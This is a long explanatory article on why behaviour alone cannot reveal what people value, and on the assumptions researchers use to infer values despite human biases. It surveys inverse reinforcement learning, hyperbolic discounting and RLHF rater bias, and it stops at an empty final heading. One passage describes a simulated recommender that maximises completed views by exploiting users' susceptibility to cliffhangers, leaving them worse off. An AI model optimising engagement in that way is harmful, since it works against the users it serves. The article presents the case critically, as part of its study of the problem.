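# Assumptions for inferring human values when behaviour alone cannot settle them

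## Why behaviour does not settle what a person values, and what a normative assumption is

Economists and computer scientists both try to infer what people value from what they choose. Economists started earlier, reasoning that someone who keeps buying the more expensive coffee presumably likes it better. Computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm takes observations of a person performing a task and searches for a goal that would make the person's behaviour sensible. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they use nearly the same mathematics and share the premise that people choose so as to get as much as they can of what they want, given what they believe.

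We need to know what people value to judge whether a change would leave them better off, or to predict what they would do in unprecedented conditions, but not to predict more of the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust give the example of the Danish tax on new cars, which has been so high for so long that it is hard to predict the effects of a cut from past data. Researchers instead estimated what Danish car buyers want, and used that to compute how other tax rates would affect their welfare. A machine that is supposed to help someone also needs to know what that person values, because copying the person's behaviour would copy their mistakes too.

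People's mistakes make it hard to infer their values from their behaviour. People put things off, forget, and give in to temptation, and many of these errors run in a consistent direction, so they do not average out. Anyone inferring values from behaviour has to decide which parts of it express what the person wants and which parts are error.

### Policy, planner and reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A *policy*, π, is a full description of what a person would do in every situation. A *reward function*, R, represents what the person values; in their set-up, it assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each pairing of a situation with an action. The *planner*, p, is whatever turns the person's values into behaviour, including all their biases and limits. A *bias* is a systematic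 departure from the behaviour that would best serve the person's values, so temptation and short-sightedness belong to p, not R.

The function p takes a reward function and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is a *decomposition* of the observed policy π when p(R) = π, which means that someone who had the values R and acted on them as p describes would do exactly what this person does.

Suppose a person smokes every day and says they want to quit. At least four decompositions predict the smoking. The starting probabilities below are invented.

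| Reading | What R favours | What p does | Probability at the start | After 1,000 more days of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | Smoking | Picks what R favours | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Tempted | Quitting | Gives in to craving | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Contrary | Quitting | Picks the opposite of what R favours | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Habitual | Neither | Repeats the habit, whatever R is | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The last two columns agree because of Bayes' rule. The odds between two explanations after an observation equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two explanations. Another day of smoking has probability 1 under each of the four readings, so the ratio is 1 every day and a thousand such days leave the odds unchanged. The same would be true if behaviour were random and every reading predicted smoking on 95% of days. A thousand smoking days in a row would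 then have probability 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, about 5 × 10⁻²³, under all four, so the ratio would still be 1.

Other observations could separate the four readings as the table states them, but a new reading can be written to fit whatever is observed. A tempted smoker, unlike a willing one, might buy nicotine patches or take the long way round to avoid the tobacconist. Once the patches are on record, though, one can describe a willing smoker whose R also rewards buying patches and announcing an intention to quit. The same can be done for anything else the smoker does or says, since a policy covers every situation and speech is behaviour. Such a smoker would seem strange, but only because we already have convictions about what people are like, and nothing in the record rules them out. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that in practice we could tell someone's motives by watching them in other circumstances,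 but they add that in doing so we are already making a huge number of assumptions.

This problem is called *underdetermination* because many pairs (R, p) fit the same policy π equally well. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) expresses it in terms of information. The pair determines the policy, but not the reverse, so H(R, p) > H(π), where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The extra information needed to identify the pair has to come from somewhere other than behaviour.

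Even complete knowledge of an agent's mechanism may not settle what the agent values. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent whose whole program fits in a sentence or two. It presses one button repeatedly until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the switch is pressed again. The agent may want the first button pressed, in which case the switch overrides its will. It may want the second pressed, in which case the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch may change what the agent wants, and it acts rationally throughout. The program is the same under all three interpretations. However, this agent has hardly any inner workings to examine, whereas a brain has a great many, and some proposals try to use them.

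### Any reward function fits any policy

For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner turns R into π. The proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial, uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Observing the policy alone therefore puts no restriction on R.

They single out three "degenerate" decompositions, which anyone can build from the policy alone. The habitual smoker combines a planner that always returns π with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The willing smoker has a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the highest-scoring action. This reading treats every slip as a goal. The contrary smoker reverses the sign of both parts, so the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and the planner takes the lowest-scoring action.

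The same change of signs works on any decomposition. Define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. This *sign reversal* fits the data perfectly but implies that the person pursues the opposite of what they value, and a helper who accepted it would work against the person on every point. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues to show how badly an assistant could do without knowing R. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best it could have achieved by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

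A simulation by Gorman and Armstrong gives a more everyday example. Each simulated user has five features that describe their taste and five that describe their susceptibility to tricks such as cliffhangers. A match on either kind raises the chance that the user watches a video to the end. When a recommender used both kinds to maximise completed views, users finished about 77% of its picks. When another always chose the video closest to the user's taste, they finished about 46%. Yet users of the first recommender fared worse, averaging around −2.4 on a scale where 0 stands for doing something else with the time, while users of the second averaged around +3. The exact figures mean little because the modellers chose the scale, but anyone who treated completed views as a measure of preference would have ranked the two recommenders in the wrong order.

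Specialists had long known about a tamer ambiguity, and the comparison shows where the damage comes from. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out what stays open when the planner is fixed in advance as *noisy rationality*, the assumption that people choose better options more often and make random errors, not systematic ones. Attach any number Φ(s) to each state s of the world, and add to the reward for each action the quantity

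Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)],

where s′ is the next state, E the expected value and β the weight the person puts on the future. The additions cancel from one step to the next, and the person behaves exactly as before. Given β and the way actions change the world, this is also the whole of the ambiguity: two reward functions produce the same policy only if they differ by a term of this form. So with the planner fixed, behaviour pins down R apart from a piece of bookkeeping. With the planner free, it does not pin down R at all.

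Behaviour also cannot show whether people are noisily rational. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, a 2025 paper, notes that any policy that gives every action some chance can be read as noisily rational under some reward function, which need not be the person's own. Suppose someone takes one of two actions 95% of the time. Under this reading, with the noise set at its standard level, that action is worth ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 units, more than the alternative, counting future consequences, even if the person regrets it every time.

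Weaker assumptions about the planner let us infer less about a person's values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if we assume only that a person learns well enough for their average shortfall to vanish over time, their behaviour in general reveals their favourite action in each state and nothing about how the other actions compare. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), work on imperfect demonstrators assumes that their errors come from exploring or learning and disappear with more data. This assumption does not cover biases that persist.

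### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this preference does not solve the problem here. They measure the complexity of a decomposition by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that produces (p, R) can also produce the policy with one short extra step, applying p to R, so no decomposition can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs can be produced from the policy in a few short steps, so they are close in complexity to the simplest possible decomposition, whatever the person is like. Sign reversal adds only a couple of minus signs, so a plausible reward function and its negative are almost equally simple.

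How close the pairs are in complexity depends on the programming language, and the proof assumes a reasonable one, in which those steps are short to write. Even pairs of comparable complexity can be far apart in probability. If each extra bit of program halves a pair's prior probability, a ten-bit difference makes the odds about a thousand to one. But which pair is favoured would depend largely on quirks of the language, which are a poor basis for deciding what somebody wants.

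There is weaker support for the further claim that the decompositions people find reasonable are more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call their argument for it mostly qualitative, and they end with a conjecture. A reasonable decomposition has to specify how strong every bias is in every situation. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, shifts what people will pay. The effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and the decomposition must contain that fact and countless others like it. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about which behaviour is rational, and a very long search for a simple recipe has failed.

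These considerations do not fully prove the conclusion. A human policy is itself enormously complex, and the shortest way to generate it might be a reasonable planner with a reasonable reward function. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. Past failures to find a recipe make this less likely but do not rule it out. Even if it were true, the reversed pair would still be almost as short.

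### Normative assumptions

The choice therefore has to rest on something besides behaviour and simplicity, which Armstrong calls a *normative assumption*. His post *Normative assumptions* defines this as an assumption that distinguishes between two pairs (p, R) and (p′, R′) even though p(R) = p′(R′), so that both predict the same behaviour. Observation can test the claim that most dieters regain the weight, so that claim is not a normative assumption, but the further claim that they regain it against their own values is one.

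Such an assumption can take two forms, which are equivalent because the order of multiplication does not affect the result. It can be an extra update, which multiplies the ratio α/α′ by a further factor after Bayes' rule has given the two pairs probabilities α and α′ following some observation. It can also be a change of prior, which applies the same factor before any observation. Suppose, in the smoker's table, that an assumption favours the tempted reading over each of the others by ten to one. If it is applied after the thousand days, it raises the probability of that reading from 0.60 to about 0.94. If it is applied at the outset instead, the probability starts at about 0.94 and the thousand days do not change it. Armstrong keeps both forms because sometimes only one is feasible to compute.

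Gorman and Armstrong compare normative assumptions to the labels that people attach to training data in machine learning. Many are too ordinary to notice. For example, we assume that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Programmers may build in such assumptions without realising it whenever they correct an "obvious" error. One proposal for finding more of these assumptions starts from the fact that people largely agree on them.

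A commenter on Armstrong's post thought a few obvious constraints would be enough to identify a person's values. The commenter had used a kitchen knife that morning to make a sandwich, not to wound themselves, which seems to rule out the reversed reading, in which people want the opposite of what they pursue. But it does so only if people do not want to be wounded, which is itself a normative assumption. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but very many others remain, a lot of them simpler than the right one, and excluding them example by example amounts to writing out the right one by hand. He wanted to see the constraints stated explicitly before he trusted them, which is a fair demand to make of any proposal.

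A normative assumption can be understood in two ways. One view treats it as evidence about values the person has independently of the assumption. It is then a claim about how certain signs relate to those values, and it is true or false even if no observation of behaviour can show which. Armstrong takes the other view in *Normative assumptions*. He argues that because observation cannot establish the assumption, it is part of the definition of the person's reward function, and there is no true reward function apart from it for the procedure to converge on. On his view, we can only judge for ourselves whether the definition is a good one. His *reward learning summary* likewise describes settling people's values as much closer to defining them than to discovering them.

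A commenter objected that this assumes moral anti-realism, roughly the view that there are no facts about what is good or what anyone ought to do, and that a realist could explain the same results equally well. This looks right as a criticism of the argument, because R could exist even if behaviour does not reveal it. To conclude that there is no R, the argument also needs the premise that only behaviour and our ways of interpreting it can make a statement about someone's values true. A person could reject that premise without being a moral realist, because what somebody wants might be a psychological fact whether or not there are moral facts.

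The definitional view also makes the probabilities harder to interpret. *Realism and Rationality* argues that a committed anti-realist cannot be uncertain about normative facts, because anti-realists think there are none. Someone who thinks the assumption defines R then has to explain what the 0.94 is a probability of. Perhaps it expresses uncertainty about what a complicated definition implies, like uncertainty about the result of a long calculation.

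The two views differ most in how they treat error. If a normative assumption is evidence, a whole society could share it and still be wrong about a person. If it is a definition, much depends on who chooses it, which raises the worry that designers will substitute their own values for the person's. On either view, each candidate assumption can be assessed by which decompositions it rules out, whether these include the sign reversal, and what it leaves open. It also matters where the assumption gives an answer that almost anyone would reject, and whether it relies on the judgement of the person, other people, or whoever wrote it down.

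## Writing down known biases and inferring them together with preferences

Psychologists and economists have described many biases in people's choices, and a modeller can use these descriptions to choose between decompositions. The modeller writes the known biases into the planner p, leaves their strength open, and infers both their strength and the person's values from behaviour. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a model of this kind for false beliefs and for plans that people make and later abandon.

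### Temptation as a discount on the future

They represent temptation by *hyperbolic discounting*. A reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how steep the discount is. With k = 1, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the $100. If both rewards are delayed by another thirty days, the values become 100/31 ≈ 3.23 and 110/32 ≈ 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. Someone who discounts rewards by the same factor for each day of delay would never switch like this.

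A *naive* planner expects to keep weighing things as they do now, so they don't foresee their own reversals, while a *sophisticated* planner predicts their future choices correctly. In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice and Beth have similar preferences and both set out for a vegetarian cafe. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route, which passes a donut store, and ends up eating donuts. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route that avoids the store.

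In the model, each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so food can be tempting and still disappoint. As an invented example, suppose donuts are worth 10 and then −6, the cafe is worth 2 and then 11, and k = 1. At the start, Alice is four steps from the donut store and six from the cafe. The donuts are worth 10/5 − 6/6 = 1.00 to her and the cafe 2/7 + 11/8 ≈ 1.66, so she heads for the cafe. When she is one step from the donut store, the donuts are worth 10/2 − 6/3 = 3.00 and the cafe, still three steps away, is worth 2/4 + 11/5 = 2.70, so she goes in for donuts. Beth foresees that she would do the same on that route, so at the start she compares donuts at 1.00 with a detour that reaches the cafe one step later, at 2/8 + 11/9 ≈ 1.47, and takes the detour. Without any discount, the cafe is worth 13 to both women and the donuts 4.

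### Working back from choices to values

An agent in this model has five parts: beliefs about the world, a reward function R, a discounting type (none, naive or sophisticated), a discount rate k and a noise level. Planning runs forwards from these. The value of an action, seen from d steps away, is its reward divided by 1 + kd, plus the expected value of whatever the agent does next, seen from d + 1 steps away. A naive agent predicts its next action using the weights for a delay of d + 1. A sophisticated agent uses the weights for a delay of zero, which are the ones that will apply when the moment comes. The agent then takes each action with probability proportional to

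e^(λ × value),

where λ = 0 means choosing at random and a very large λ means always taking the best action. The model therefore keeps noisy rationality and adds the systematic errors to it.

To infer the five parts from observed choices, Evans and colleagues give every combination of them a prior probability, spread evenly over bounded ranges, and update it using Bayes' rule. If Alice knows the area, the two main explanations for her walk are that her choices are very noisy and that she is naive and prefers the cafe, but not too strongly for donuts to tempt her. If Beth's detour takes her past a noodle shop that happens to be closed, another possible explanation is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

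In another example the same agent goes to lunch three times, eats donuts twice, and once takes Beth's detour to the cafe. A model without temptation infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the cafe visit as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the cafe. This is only modestly above even, and it rises if the modeller chooses a prior that makes high noise less likely.

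Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks, assuming that people are good at reading one another's preferences in familiar settings. In the first experiment, 120 people saw earlier walks that suggested a liking for the cafe and then rated four explanations of a new one. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding it highest for Beth's. In the second, 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, with no background about either. People and the model agreed on the three leading explanations of each walk, but false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation. Temptation explains these walks only if the rewards are finely balanced, as they were in the invented numbers.

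In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 27 of them (54%) inferred a preference for the cafe. Evans and colleagues report a 95% interval of ±7 percentage points, which seems to be a mistake. The standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46/50) ≈ 0.07, and a 95% interval is about twice that, or ±14 points, so the result is hard to distinguish from an even split. This makes it weak evidence that people reason as the model does. It still counts against the idea that people equate what someone chooses most with what they value most, since nearly everyone should then have answered donuts.

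### What the list of biases takes for granted

The method requires the list of biases to be complete, or at least any missing biases to behave like random noise. Someone must also decide in advance that each item on the list is a bias and not part of what the person wants.

This second requirement is a normative assumption in the strict sense. In the equations, the discount 1/(1 + kd) is in p and the undiscounted rewards are in R, which makes Alice's lunch a lapse. One could keep every equation but assume that Alice wants, at any moment, whatever has the highest discounted value at that moment. The predictions would be the same, but Alice would have wanted the donuts when she ate them, and a helper who steered her past the store would have thwarted her.

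Together the two requirements exclude the sign reversal, because λ cannot fall below zero and so no agent in the model favours worse actions over better ones. They also exclude a planner that repeats a fixed habit whatever R is. They do not settle how to divide the explanation between noise, false belief, temptation and taste. Economists face the same difficulty, since choices alone do not determine someone's rewards, discounting and beliefs all at once. Rawat and Rust describe how economists often get round it by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities and by fixing the discount rate beforehand. Evans and colleagues assume neither, so their inferences depend more on their priors.

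Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that anyone can write down an adequate list of biases. His "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and knowledge of the person's whole policy. He thinks this problem is wide open, even though it assumes away every practical obstacle. To do better than the person, and not just imitate them, a machine needs a model of their errors to determine which parts of their behaviour to discard. Christiano calls this model "the main affair" and expects it to be no easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Machine learning cannot supply it in the usual way, by rewarding accurate predictions, because accuracy does not separate the good parts of a decision from the bad.

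Steinhardt and Evans largely accept this, and Evans also worked on the restaurant model. They give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. They say this doesn't show that he values smoking. They think people judge such cases by their experience of addiction, which is hard to turn into formal assumptions.

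Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. A defender could add that an incomplete list of biases may still be much better than none. How much better depends on how far the inferred preferences are off when the model of the person is somewhat wrong.

### The cost of a wrong model

Steinhardt and Evans simulated someone who has nine days to write a paper and finishes it on the last day. One model assumed a rational writer with some random noise, and the other also allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After six days of delay, the first model assigned a very high probability to the writer not caring about the paper. When the writer finished it, that model explained the whole episode as noise, and its estimate returned roughly to its starting point. The second model never assigned a high probability to the writer not caring.

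A wrong model can also predict well. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. The theory that this person enjoys boring tasks is right on 99% of days. A theory that includes the goal could be right every day, but a small error in how it represents the person's plan might bring it below 99%, and selecting for accuracy would then give the wrong values. The mistake would show once a shortcut to the goal appeared, because the first theory wrongly predicts the person will ignore it.

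In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured the harm from such errors more systematically. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions, and 64 hypotheses about the rewards. They simulated people who depart from rational planning in one of eight ways, including short-sightedness, optimism and overestimating their control over events. An observer who knew the type and strength of the departure could learn more about the rewards from seven of the eight than from perfectly rational behaviour.

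A bias can make people's values easier to infer, because it can make people with different values act differently. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake. If the four reward functions are equally likely at the start, an observer has ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats of uncertainty about which one a driver has. Watching the short-sighted drivers removed 0.70 nats, about as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question, compared with 0.004 nats for the far-sighted drivers.

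The advantage disappears when the observer mistakes the bias for random noise. Chan and colleagues scored each inference by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer who learns nothing and considers all 64 hypotheses equally likely scores ln 64 ≈ 4.2. One who becomes confident of the wrong answer and gives the true one a probability of 0.001 scores 6.9. Treating a biased person as noisily rational often led to errors of this kind, and inferring nothing could be better. In many cases, though, identifying the type of bias was enough, even when the observer got its strength wrong. Even modelling short-sightedness with the wrong formula did better than treating it as noise.

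Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether small errors in the model of the person always mean small errors in the inferred rewards. In the worst case they do not. When actions vary continuously, there can be a person whose behaviour differs from the model as little as one likes and whose inferred rewards are nonetheless badly wrong. The proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the observer happens to record, which is unlikely to occur by chance. Under a further condition, the expected squared error in the rewards is at most

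(2/c) × D,

where D measures the average gap between the person's behaviour and the model, and c is a positive constant from the condition. The condition says roughly that if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further does not make that action attractive again. Many natural biases seem to satisfy it, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that does not.

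They also collected data from ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash short of the landing pad. The researchers' estimate of the pad's location steadily improved as they moved their model from near-perfect play towards how people really played.

These results answer part of Christiano's objection by showing that a model of errors can be useful without being perfect. They do not show how to recognise an improvement when nobody knows the right answer. Hong and colleagues knew the pad's location because they had chosen it, and their theorem sets underdetermination aside by assuming that the data determine a single best reward function. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because they saw no way to check real people's values. If they had asked volunteers what they wanted, the biases under study might have distorted the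 answers.

Errors about a person's options can do as much harm as errors about their biases. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, a 2021 paper, shows that if a robot is wrong enough about what someone could have chosen, their choice may be the worst, under their true reward function, of the options the robot thinks they had. The robot then updates strongly towards the opposite of what they value. A mistake about the person's options can therefore bring back the sign reversal that the method excludes from p.

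### What the right model leaves open

Modelling the right bias at the right strength may not be enough to infer a person's preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that even unlimited data about a hyperbolic discounter generally leave too many possible reward functions to determine what the person should do if they stopped discounting hyperbolically.

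In their gym example, buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, the benefits one step later 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so a naive person buys the membership. Once at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they tend to go home. A second person has a reward of 1 for buying the membership, −1 for exercising, and 0 for the later benefits. This person also values buying at 1 and exercising at −1 when each choice comes up. With the same level of noise, the same naive planner therefore produces identical behaviour from both sets of rewards. Yet without discounting, the first person does best to buy the membership and exercise, for a total of −1 − 16 + 30 = 13, while the second does best to buy it and go home.

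An observer who had seen both people in other situations might be able to tell them apart. For instance, if the benefits sometimes came without the exercise, only the first person would seek them out. But here the ambiguity leaves a helper unsure whether to encourage the person to exercise.

### Telling a bias from the circumstances

*From Observation to Intervention* gives conditions under which a modeller cannot infer someone's biases from their behaviour. In its setting, a user repeatedly picks from several options that succeed with unknown probabilities, and learns from the results. An observer sees the picks but not the results. Suppose one option succeeds 80% of the time, but the user registers only half of its successes. The user then behaves exactly like an unbiased user for whom the option succeeds 40% of the time. This is a *static* bias, one that distorts results in the same way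 whatever the user believes. No analysis of the picks can distinguish a user with such a bias from an unbiased one in a different environment, and classifiers trained on simulated picks did no better than chance.

Confirmation bias works differently, because the distortion depends on what the user already believes. The surer they are that an option is good, the more of its failures they explain away. An observer can test for this bias by making a favoured option fail on purpose. Unbiased users soon give the option up, but biased users keep choosing it. In simulations, the observer could reliably tell the two types apart after 16 rounds if it also forced users to keep picking the option, and after 27 if users chose freely. Letting users choose took longer but put unbiased users through about ten forced failures instead of 16. Forced failures reveal nothing about some static biases, though.

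These simulations involved no humans. The researchers consider 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use, and they would prohibit fabricated results. Better experiments would still not determine which decomposition of the whole policy is correct, because forced failures only produce more behaviour. Forced failures work here because the observer considers only two kinds of user and assumes that both want the options to succeed.

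*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) adds limited attention to the list of biases. Its simulated drivers plan well but notice only part of the scene, and may be inclined to overlook ice, for example. Twelve minutes of simulated driving, in scenes recorded from real traffic, were enough to estimate three such inclinations. However, the researchers specified the possible biases in advance and assumed they knew the drivers' reward function.

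In a simpler driving world, a tendency to ignore traffic cones could be estimated more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried such a heavy penalty that even drivers inclined to ignore parked cars mostly paid attention to them, so the bias rarely showed in their behaviour. A bias that people usually overcome because the stakes are high may therefore be hard to detect until they fail to overcome it.

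### Biases in the people who train language models

Developers of language models face a version of this problem when they train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. They usually fit a *reward model*, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and treat raters' errors as noise of a fixed strength. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' state can bias their judgements in a consistent direction on certain kinds of question. The reward model is then likely to learn this error along with the preference, and collecting more of the same data may not help.

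*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a separate noise level for each judgement. A second language model estimates the probability that a bias affected the judgement, and training takes the estimate into account. This improved the learned rewards even when the second model detected biases imperfectly. But somebody still has to decide what the second model should count as a bias.

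Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that, under certain conditions, one can remove the influence of an identified bias by using a measurable stand-in for it, such as the length of an answer. They also show that when nobody has identified the bias, one can compare raters and keep only the factors that influence all of them. This works only if every rater responds to everything that matters and no irrelevant factor sways them all. If every rater favours longer answers for no good reason, the method will count length as part of what people want.

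## Assuming people are roughly competent, or that some of their goals are known

If nobody can write down people's biases in advance, a machine might learn them from behaviour, along with people's values. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who allows only for random errors cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. We assume the former because we know people tend to underestimate how long things take. Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions to learn such tendencies from data, because behaviour alone cannot separate how people plan from what they value.

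### The assumptions and what they rule out

The *shared-planner* assumption is that a person plans the same way in sufficiently similar tasks, so what they want (R) may change from task to task, but p does not. This counts against the habitual reading, in which p ignores R. Suppose someone walks through the same building on two days, to the canteen on Monday and the library on Tuesday. A planner that ignored what they wanted would send them to the same place both times. Such a planner could still fit their behaviour if it stored a separate answer for each occasion, so Shah and colleagues also favour simple planners.

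Sign reversal survives this assumption, because the reversed planner −p is just as uniform across tasks as p, and almost as simple.

*Near-optimality* is the assumption that people do reasonably well at getting what they want. It excludes the reversed reading of a competent person, because −p does about as badly as possible as measured by −R. It does not exclude the willing reading, in which people want exactly what they do, and if anything favours it, because such people never make mistakes. The experiments limited this problem by attaching rewards only to places, so a simulated person could value reaching a square but not an action such as turning left.

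The *known-reward* assumption is that the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks. The observer can then learn how the person's behaviour relates to their wants, and use this to interpret their behaviour in other tasks. If the person mostly moves towards what they are known to want, the observer can rule out the sign reversal. If the person falls short in some regular way, the observer can count this as an error, which assuming near-optimality alone would not justify. But the observer can apply these findings to other tasks only if the planner is the same there, so this assumption also needs the shared-planner assumption.

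### Learning a planner step by step

Shah and colleagues represented the planner with a neural network. It takes a map and a reward for each square, and outputs the probability of each move from every square. It approximates a standard planning method, which repeatedly updates the value of each square using the values of the squares one move away. After ten rounds, a square's value can reflect rewards about ten steps away. Adjustable weights control these updates, so training can make the network plan well or badly.

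There are two ways to fit the network to observed moves. Adjusting the weights while holding the rewards fixed teaches the network how the person plans. Adjusting the rewards while holding the weights fixed gives an estimate of what a person who plans that way must want. In both cases, the computer makes many small changes, each of which reduces the mismatch between the predicted and observed moves.

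When the person's rewards are known for some tasks, the algorithm first trains the weights on those tasks. It then freezes the weights and infers the rewards in the remaining tasks.

When the algorithm assumes only that the person is near-optimal, it has no known rewards for them, so it starts with simulated data. It generates random maps and rewards, computes the best moves, and trains the network to imitate them. Next it freezes the network's weights and estimates the real person's rewards by assuming that the person plans perfectly. Finally, it adjusts the weights and rewards together, starting from those estimates, so that the network can learn the person's biases. The near-optimality assumption therefore only sets the starting point. The network can move far from perfect planning, but small adjustments tend to settle on a nearby solution.

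### What the assumptions achieved

The tests used random 14 by 14 grids, each with seven squares carrying a positive or negative reward. Moves sometimes failed and sent the agent sideways. There were six kinds of simulated agent: a perfect planner, the naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters of the previous section, a short-sighted agent, one that overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and one that underestimated this. Each kind also had a noisy version. For each agent the algorithms received 8,000 demonstrations, and the known-reward method used 7,000 of these, with their rewards, to learn the planner. Shah and colleagues repeated everything ten times.

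To score an inferred reward function, they computed the best plan for it and measured how much true reward that plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The table shows average scores for the six noise-free agents, the six noisy ones, and all twelve.

| Assumption about the planner | Noise-free agents | Noisy agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 87% | 47% | 67% |
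| Noisily rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Near-optimal start, weights and rewards adjusted together | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Near-optimal start, adjusted in turn | 84% | 86% | 85% |
| No such start, adjusted together | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| No such start, adjusted in turn | −4% | −4% | −4% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either standard model, but mostly not because the network had learned systematic biases. For noise-free agents, five of which were biased, assuming perfect rationality did as well as learning. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, which is enough for the observer to score well. Many biases therefore did not hurt the observer's score on this task. Starting from a near-optimal planner mainly meant that the observer did not have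 to know whether the agent was noisy.

Learning a bias helped most clearly with the noisy hyperbolic discounters. The known-reward method scored about 99% for both naive and sophisticated discounters, while assuming noisy rationality scored 77% and 75%. The near-optimal start scored about the same as assuming noisy rationality, with 76% and 77%.

Using a neural network as the planner also reduced the reward recovered. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation, they recovered 98% of the attainable reward for the perfect planner, compared with 87% for the known-reward method. Their text gives 86% for the near-optimal start, but their full results list that figure under the version adjusted in turn and give 88% for the joint version, which they describe as their method. The loss is about ten percentage points with either figure.

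They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the planner. This is true for the noise-free agents, where the exact calculation averaged 96% even though it ignored their biases. For the noisy agents it averaged only 48%, well below the learned planners, although an exact calculation that allowed for noise might have beaten both. Better networks should reduce the loss, but they would not remove the need for the assumptions.

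### Good predictions with worthless values

A model can predict behaviour well without recovering values, as the versions without a near-optimal start show. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and used each fitted model to predict the agents' moves. The version that adjusted weights and rewards together predicted better without the start for all twelve agents. For the perfect planner, it predicted 72% of moves without the start and 64% with it. Yet the rewards it inferred without that start were almost worthless.

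That comparison is less secure because the full results list exactly 2.6% as the score for all twelve agents. This would be a strange coincidence if the inferred rewards depended on the agent at all, so there may be a reporting error. The versions adjusted in turn do not have this problem and show much the same thing. They predicted 63% of the perfect planner's moves both with and without the start, but the inferred rewards scored 86% with it and −4% without it.

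The exact calculation, by contrast, predicted only 26% of the perfect planner's moves, little better than guessing among the five available, but its inferred rewards scored 98%. Several moves are often equally good, which makes it hard to predict the one an agent will choose but matters little for inferring where it wants to go. The model with the most accurate predictions was almost the worst one for learning values.

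Scores near zero also suggest that the rewards inferred by the models without the initialisation had little to do with the real ones. If these models had inferred the real rewards with their signs reversed, an agent planning with them would have headed for the worst squares and scored far below zero.

### Winning at tennis as a known goal

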